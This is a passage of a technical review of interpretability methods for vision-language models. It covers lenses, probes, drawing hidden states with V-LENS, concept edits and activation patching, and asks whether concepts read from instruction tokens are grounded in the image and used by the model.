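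The colour column needs some caution because the question usually names the colour, so a network could get "blue" from the prompt without using the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separately examined properties that the question left out. The networks could still predict these well above chance from a few dozen scores, though less accurately than the properties the question named.

The network uses the exact scores of the 66 words, and the pattern of scores can reveal that the sphere is rubber even if "rubber" isn't one of the words. A printed list without scores loses this information, so these results don't mean that a person could read the scene from the list.

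The study also shows how a probe can fail when the information is present. Accuracy on colour fell to 12%, no better than guessing, when the probe used the scores of about 500 words, including the 66 that had given 79%. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted, learning accidental details of its training examples. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that "describe" contains nothing about the dog.

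### Drawing a hidden state

Some newer models can generate images as well as text, which makes a very different kind of reading possible. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, take the hidden state of a word and have the same model draw it. They call the method V-LENS. (Huang and Wang use "V-Lens" for their reading of the image encoder, which is unrelated.)

The model first processes a question such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" Braun and colleagues take the hidden state $h$ of "animal" after some layer $\ell$ and adjust it to look like a typical state at another layer, $R$:

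$$v = \mu_R + s_R\,\frac{D(h - \mu_\ell)}{\lVert D(h - \mu_\ell) \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_R$ are the average states at the two layers, $D$ rescales each number to its usual spread at layer $R$, and $s_R$ is the usual distance from $\mu_R$. The vector $v$ replaces "thing" in a separate request, "a photo of a thing", and the model generates a picture. If the picture shows an elephant, the hidden state of "animal" contained information beyond the word itself.

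Three other models judge what each picture shows. A reading succeeds if at least two judges recognise the right object in at least two of three pictures. The judges were correct on 146 of 156 test pictures, and human raters agreed with them on at least 88%.

The main control uses the same word in different contexts. "Trunk" ends a description of an elephant in one question and of a tree in another, so a model that always drew elephants for "trunk" would fail. Both pictures had to be right:

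| Model | Unnamed objects (30 pairs) | Words with two meanings (20 words) |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 2 | 12.5 |
| Show-o2 | 8 | 15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 4 | 15 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 6 | 15 |

Each word with two meanings, such as "seal" for the animal and for the wax, appeared twice in a sentence, and the scores are averages over two orders. Most models drew the right meaning for most words, but they rarely drew both unnamed objects.

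Braun and colleagues estimate chance by randomly swapping the two labels within each pair. For unnamed objects, this estimate is about half the actual score in every model, which makes the results look less impressive than they are. Even a perfect method would have a chance estimate of half its score, because each correct pair has a 50% chance of being swapped and becoming wrong. The p-values are more useful. Show-o2's is 0.004, or about $1/2^8$, as expected if eight pairs were right and none had the two objects reversed.

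### Pictures against words

Braun and colleagues also applied the word-based lenses to the hidden states they had drawn. They used questions like the one about the land animal, keeping only those a model answered correctly without naming the connecting object. A lens succeeded if the object's name was among its top ten words. The last three columns use the best later token and layer.

| Model | V-LENS at "animal" | Logit lens at "animal" | Jacobian lens at "animal" | V-LENS later | Logit lens later | Jacobian lens later |
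|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 10 of 15 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Show-o2 | 10 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 10 of 14 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8 of 12 | 1 | not tested | 1 | 8 | not tested |

At the last word of the description ("animal" in the example), the pictures showed the object in about two thirds of cases, while the word lists almost never contained it. The tuned lens never found the object there. At later tokens, it succeeded 20 times across the four models, compared with 33 for the logit lens. This is expected, since the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the next word.

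The choice of layer explains some of the gap. The readings at "animal" come from layer 8 of 28 in BAGEL and layer 9 of 32 in HunyuanImage-3.0, where word-based lenses are unreliable. In Show-o2 they come from the last layer, where the next word dominates the list. The scoring also favors the pictures. A judge only has to choose the elephant over one alternative object, "both" or "neither", whereas the word "elephant" has to outrank nearly the whole vocabulary. Comparing the score of "elephant" with the scores of other animals would be a fairer test.

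The success rate also fell on a fresh set of questions. V-LENS showed the unnamed object in 33% of them, averaged over three models, even though each question allowed several attempts at different words and layers. The rate was 3% when the request contained only the word, without its hidden state. The hidden state clearly adds information that the word lacks, but two thirds is too high an estimate of the success rate. On the same questions, a Jacobian map scored 27% and copying the hidden state unchanged scored 25%, so the Jacobian correction made little difference to the pictures.

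A wrong picture is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know what a word refers to. BAGEL could usually name what "it" referred to in a text, such as a sandwich someone ate. But across 20 pairs of such texts, its pictures of "it" never showed the right object for both texts in a pair.

V-LENS can't read LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't generate images, and the prompts in these tests contained no photograph. But the tests do show that the hidden states of ordinary words can hold a concept those words don't name. In one case, Braun and colleagues told Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while copying an unrelated sentence. All three pictures generated from the hidden state of "the" in the copy showed a bicycle. None did when the instruction mentioned a rose or was missing. The hidden state of "the" in "Describe the image" could therefore plausibly hold a concept from a photograph, such as a dog.

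### What a disagreement means

The methods agree most clearly that the last layers are a poor place to look for unspoken concepts. The Jacobian lens switches to the next word there. Show-o2's pictures change similarly just before the answer, with the unnamed object appearing in 11 of 15 cases at layer 24 and in none at layer 27. The model can still draw from layer 27, since objects named in a plain sentence appeared in all 15 cases at both layers. So if "dog" is missing from the last layer's list for "describe", it may have been readable a few layers earlier.

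In the middle layers, "dog" may appear with the Jacobian lens but not with the logit lens. This may be because the layer uses different coordinates from the final layer, or because the word is one the model is likely to use later. In the first third of the layers, the same disagreement is more likely to be noise, and it's worth checking how often the logit lens finds a correct word that the Jacobian lens misses.

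If a probe or a picture reveals a dog but no word list does, the information is most likely present in a form that doesn't raise "dog" very far up the list. It is harder to interpret cases where a word list reveals an object and a picture doesn't. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens found the unnamed object at later tokens in 8 of 12 questions, while the pictures showed it in only one. The words could be false matches, since the search covered many tokens and layers, but the drawing method also misses things that a model can name.

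Agreement with other methods can help rule out an error in the projection, but only changing the image can show that a word came from it. If language patterns the model has learned put "dog" into the hidden state of "describe", every good method should find "dog" there, whether or not the photograph contains a dog.

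## Does the model use the concepts that can be read from it?

A concept is readable if some method finds it in a hidden state, and grounded if it is there because of the input image. A concept can be both without the model's answer depending on it. For example, "dog" may be grounded in the hidden state of the instruction token "describe", while the "dog" in the model's answer comes directly from the image tokens. Erasing "dog" from that hidden state would then not change the answer.

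It is unsurprising for a token to carry information that the model doesn't use, because attention copies a lot into each token, later tokens retrieve only some of it, and training does little to remove harmless copies. To find out whether the model uses a copy, a researcher has to change the hidden state partway through a run and check whether the answer changes.

| Claim | Test | What the test leaves open |
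|---|---|---|
| "Dog" is readable at "describe" | Project the hidden state | Whether the word came from the image |
| "Dog" is grounded there | Swap the photograph | Whether the answer depends on it |
| The model uses "dog" from there | Change only that information and compare the answers | Whether the model has other copies to fall back on |

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used probes to find the order of objects in the image tokens, but noted that this alone didn't show that the answer depended on the order. To test this, it swapped the tokens for the left and right strips of a picture with those from another picture, and the answer changed as expected. Swapping only the tokens on the objects didn't reliably change the answer, because the background tokens held the order too. An edit that misses some copies of the information can therefore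 make a concept look unused even if the model uses it.

### The lamp that wasn't there

In July 2026, one author tried the Jacobian lens, which maps a hidden state forward before projecting it, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The study was small, with 39 photographs and 13 kinds of object. Asked whether there was a lamp in photographs without one, the model said yes 39 times out of 39. Yet the readings at the image tokens separated present objects from absent ones. These are median ranks among 32,000 vocabulary entries:

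| Object | Jacobian lens | Plain logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent and not named | 430 | 3,142 |

The plain logit lens gives the same order with wider gaps, so the result doesn't depend on the newer method.

The author then asked the model to choose between two options, as in "a lamp or a dog?", with each pair in both orders. It was right 77 times out of 78, counting "Dalmatian" as a dog. Its one mistake was calling a phone a car. So the model could use information from the picture when forced to choose, though this doesn't show which tokens it used.

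The model also said yes all 39 times the object was there, so its answer didn't depend on the picture. Its wrong answers therefore don't show that it detected the lamp's absence and said yes anyway. The likely reason for the constant "Yes" is that the prompt put the question before the image. Abhinandan and colleagues saw the same result on POPE with that order. The 39 wrong answers probably reflect an unusual prompt more than the way the model makes up objects in normal use.

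That order also means that the question's tokens could hold no image content, so the experiment can't test for visual words at instruction tokens. The image tokens could attend to the question, however, and naming the lamp raised its rank at those tokens from about 430th to 111th, although no photograph contained one. Song and colleagues' prompts couldn't reveal such an effect, because they never named anything absent from the image.

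Earlier text can have a similar effect during a long answer. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* that a model which has just written "knife" may represent a fork that isn't in the picture, and they report supporting evidence from a linear probe on LLaVA.

The changes a question makes to the image tokens can affect the model's answer. In a test with overlapping shapes, Song and colleagues froze the image tokens of the object being asked about from a chosen layer onwards, so that the prompt could no longer change them. This made the model less confident in its answer.

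### Swapping a dog for a cat

The author of the lamp experiment also edited concepts. The Jacobian lens gives a direction in the hidden state for "dog" and another for "cat", and the edit exchanges how much of each is present:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(a_{\text{dog}} - a_{\text{cat}})(v_{\text{cat}} - v_{\text{dog}})$$

Here $v_{\text{dog}}$ and $v_{\text{cat}}$ are the directions, $a_{\text{dog}}$ and $a_{\text{cat}}$ are the amounts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a hidden state has 3 units of "dog" and 1 of "cat", a strength of 1 changes these to 1 and 3, and a strength of 1.5 changes them to 0 and 4.

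After the edit, the model described a Dalmatian on a grassy field as a cat with black and white spots. The spots stayed, so the edit seems to have been fairly specific. But replacing "car" with "plane" also made the model describe a sky that wasn't in the photograph.

As a control, exchanging two words unrelated to the picture, at the same strength, didn't change the model's preference. This control matters because any large enough change to a hidden state can disturb an answer.

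At a strength of 1, which is an exact exchange, the model was evenly split between the two animals, and it fully switched only at about 1.25 to 1.5. If the two directions held everything the model used to tell dogs from cats, an exact exchange should have made "cat" as likely an answer as "dog" had been. The tie suggests that a good part of the evidence for a dog lies in other directions. Going past 1 also pushes the hidden states towards values they may never take in normal use.

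These edits covered the prompt's tokens and the image tokens together. Editing the generated words as well made the model repeat "cat". The result doesn't isolate the instruction tokens, and with 576 image tokens in the input, the prompt's tokens may have contributed nothing. It also comes from one author, one model and a few dozen photographs.

### From a flag to a capital

Turning "dog" into "cat" in an answer is a fairly weak test, since the edit strengthens the very word that the researcher then looks for. Huang and Wang used questions in which the edited concept is only a step towards the answer. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a picture of the Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital. Then they replaced the part of the hidden state related to the country with the same part from a run on the Australian flag:

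$$h' = (I - P)\,h_{\text{Canada}} + P\,h_{\text{Australia}}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the component of a vector that lies along a chosen set of word directions. Everything outside those directions still comes from the Canadian run. The answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Canberra", even though the set excluded words for the capital.

The result depended heavily on which words' directions were exchanged. Exchanging only the directions for "Canada" and "Australia" changed the answer to "Which country is this?" but left the answer about the capital as "Ottawa". Across many pairs of flags, exchanging the directions for about eight names, spellings and translations per country redirected fewer than half of the capital answers. Exchanging five directions per country redirected nearly all of them when Huang and Wang picked the directions that best reconstructed the hidden state. The words at the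 top of a projected list may therefore be a poor guide to the part of the state that later layers use.

However, the Australian run was answering the same question, so in late layers its hidden state presumably already contained some of "Canberra". Because word directions overlap, the copied part could have carried some of the answer as well as the country.

Huang and Wang also tested whether the country directions were enough to produce the capital, and whether the model needed them. To test the first, they gave the model a plain grey image and inserted the country component from the flag run. With 35 directions, the model then produced the right capital in about 85% of cases. To test the second, they put the grey image's component into the flag run. This rarely made the answer wrong, and the component was both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases.

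So the model can work out the capital from this component, but it can usually work it out another way too. Likewise, if removing "dog" from a hidden state has no effect, the model could still be able to use "dog" from that state but have another way to produce the same output. Huang and Wang read concepts in the language model from the final position and the image tokens, so their results don't show what the model does with a concept stored at "describe".

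### Readable evidence behind wrong answers

Wrong answers offer another way to distinguish the information a model contains from the information it uses. Veikherman and colleagues examined how often the evidence for the right answer was available when the model got a question wrong. They used photographs with labelled objects and questions about colour, material and shape, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" The image came before the question, so anything they read at the image tokens had to come from the picture or the model's own associations.

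Their probe combines evidence for the object with evidence for the right attribute. It is good but imperfect, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The share of the model's errors where the probe finds evidence may therefore differ from the true share, so they also derive a lower bound on the true share.

Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the model had the evidence, and $m$ the share in which the probe finds none. They add noise to the object and measure that second share again, calling it here $m_{\text{noise}}$. They assume that the probe comes up empty at least this often when the evidence is truly missing. Errors with missing evidence then account for at least $m_{\text{noise}}(1-\mu)$ of all errors, which can't exceed $m$. Rearranging gives

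$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{m}{m_{\text{noise}}}$$

For LLaVA-1.6, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that this share was about 69% after the noise.

| Model | Errors with readable evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% |

The true share could be below the bound if the assumption behind the bound is wrong. For example, the model's memory might supply "red" for a fire engine, as it can for a strawberry, and the probe would count that as evidence. The noise test wouldn't necessarily reveal this mistake, because noise over the fire engine hides the object as well as its colour.

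Veikherman and colleagues also tried to make the model use the evidence. They multiplied the attention weights from the question's tokens to the object's patches by about 7.4, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with readable evidence and 12% of those without, but also made about 5% of the right answers wrong. The higher correction rate for errors with readable evidence supports their account. Some corrections may be luck, because the prompt listed 5 to 15 options and a model that changes a wrong answer will sometimes pick the right one.

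Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, reach a similar conclusion with recoloured objects. They tested whether the blue is missing from a model's hidden states when the model calls a blue banana yellow. In ten models, linear probes detected the pictured colour almost equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong.

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a partial exception. Replacing the normal picture with the recoloured one changed its hidden states about 20% more when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, so weak evidence may explain some of its errors. The paper also reports that the gap between the two colours' final scores predicts how often each model succeeds, which is nearly inevitable because those scores decide the answer.

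### A useful detector doesn't show use

If made-up objects leave no trace at the image tokens, the logit lens should be able to detect them. Wang, Yang and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Same Attention, Different Truths* (August 2026). They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs. For each object in a description, they took the three image tokens that received the most attention in layers 20 to 27 and projected them onto the vocabulary. They flagged the object as made up if none of the three top words was close to it in meaning.

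| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' detector | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.793 |
| Best F1 among three earlier methods | 0.650 | 0.722 | 0.684 |

The content of the patches that received attention helped distinguish real objects from made-up ones, but the amount of attention did not, since it was about the same for both.

Wang and colleagues then hid those patches and had the model write a new description. The made-up object disappeared in about two thirds of cases. They attribute these cases to blurry or ambiguous areas, such as a round ceramic shape that the model mistook for a bowl. In the rest, the object stayed and the model's attention moved to other patches. A typical example is a microwave in a kitchen without one. The newly attended patches often gave correct words for what they showed, but the model still wrote "microwave", so the correct words were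 readable but had little influence on that part of the answer. However, hiding any part of a photograph can change a description, so some of the disappearances may have little to do with those particular patches.

They also added the scores read from the image tokens to the model's output scores for the stubborn cases. With both remedies, the share of descriptions containing a made-up object fell from 49.8% to 26.8%. The readings evidently contained information that the normal output had not used. But it was the researchers who used it here, by feeding it back into the output. A detector can work well on information that the model does not use, including a detector that reads instruction tokens.

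### Replacing everything at the question's tokens

The most relevant interventions change only the hidden states of the question's tokens. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran models on two images with the same question but different answers. In every layer, they replaced the hidden states of the question's tokens in one run with those from the other. If the answer changes to match the other image, the model is using image information stored in those states. If the answer still matches the original image, the model is getting its information elsewhere.

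A second test replaced the image with random noise and inserted the question's hidden states from a normal run, to check whether those states hold enough information to answer without the image. The results are for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Task | Images | Answer follows the question's tokens | Correct with a noise image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | Coloured shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Name an object | Photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% |
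| Relate two objects | Coloured shapes | 98.0% | 100% |
| Relate two objects | Photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Locate an object | Coloured shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Locate an object | Photographs | 89.9% | 95.8% |

The rows for naming an object show that a concept can be readable and grounded without the model using it. The question's tokens hold enough information to pick the right name for most photographs, but when the picture is also available and conflicts with them, the model almost always answers from the picture. For questions such as whether one object is left or right of another, it relies on the question's tokens instead. Salazar and colleagues report that the main findings also hold in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5.

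The same results explain why attention knockouts can mislead. Blocking the final position from attending to the image barely changed accuracy on any task, but Salazar and colleagues argue that the model switches to the question's tokens when the direct route is closed. Accuracy can therefore hold up under a knockout even if the model normally uses the blocked route.

The prompt can also change which tokens the model uses. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model started to depend on the question's tokens to name an object. Rewording the question without changing the task or the answer format did not have this effect.

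However, Salazar and colleagues count only the question's words, not the chat template's special tokens, so information that seems to go directly from the image to the final position could pass through a template token. That would fit the attention-head study of LLaVA-1.5, in which the label before the answer mattered far more than the question's words. The test also makes the question's tokens conflict with the picture. In a normal run they agree, so the tokens may add some support that the test can't detect.

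Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did a similar swap with the recoloured objects, but in only one layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing the hidden states of all tokens switched 78% of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one. Replacing only the image tokens switched 77%, and only the text tokens 1%. No model they tested exceeded 2% for text tokens. Their conclusion that text tokens play no causal part in these answers is too strong, because after a swap in a single layer the text tokens can receive the original colour from the image tokens again in the next. For simple questions about one object, though, the result agrees with that of Salazar and colleagues, who swapped in every layer.

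### The experiment that would settle it

Replacing a whole hidden state changes everything it contains, so it can't show that the model uses the particular content behind the word "dog". For that, someone would have to edit the word's direction at the instruction tokens and nowhere else:

1. Find photographs for which "dog" is a grounded visual word at an instruction token, and choose the layer on a separate set of photographs.
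2. At the instruction tokens, set the amount of "dog" to its average for photographs without dogs. Leave the image tokens, the template tokens and the final position alone.
3. Repeat the edit in all later layers, because the instruction tokens could otherwise pick up the dog again from its patches.
4. Measure how much the score of the correct answer drops.
5. Do the same with an unrelated word, such as "piano", moving the hidden state equally far.

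With unit vectors $\hat v$ for "dog" and $\hat u$ for "piano", the two edits are

$$h'_{\text{dog}} = h - (a - \bar a)\,\hat v, \qquad h'_{\text{piano}} = h - (a - \bar a)\,\hat u$$

where $a$ is the amount of "dog" in the hidden state and $\bar a$ is the average without dogs. If the first edit lowers the score of the correct answer clearly more than the second over many photographs, the answer depends on that content. Because the final position stays untouched, the edit can affect the answer only if a later token retrieves the changed information.

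No published study appears to have done this for instruction tokens. Salazar and colleagues come closest, but they replace whole states. The dog-to-cat edits target single words but also include the image tokens. Neo and colleagues removed image tokens, with random removals as a control, but left the prompt unchanged.

The choice of question would matter as much as the edit. "What animal is this?" is a poor choice because Salazar and colleagues changed only 3.3% of answers to such questions by replacing everything at the question's tokens, and removing one word's direction is unlikely to change more. Listing "dog" among the options would make the instruction tokens more important, but "dog" would then be in the prompt and no longer count as a visual word. A question like "Is the animal to the left or right of the tree?" looks more promising for a first attempt, because the model has to locate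 the dog without the prompt naming it, and it relies on the question's tokens for questions about relations. Even then, the edit may need several directions for the dog, as it did for the flags.
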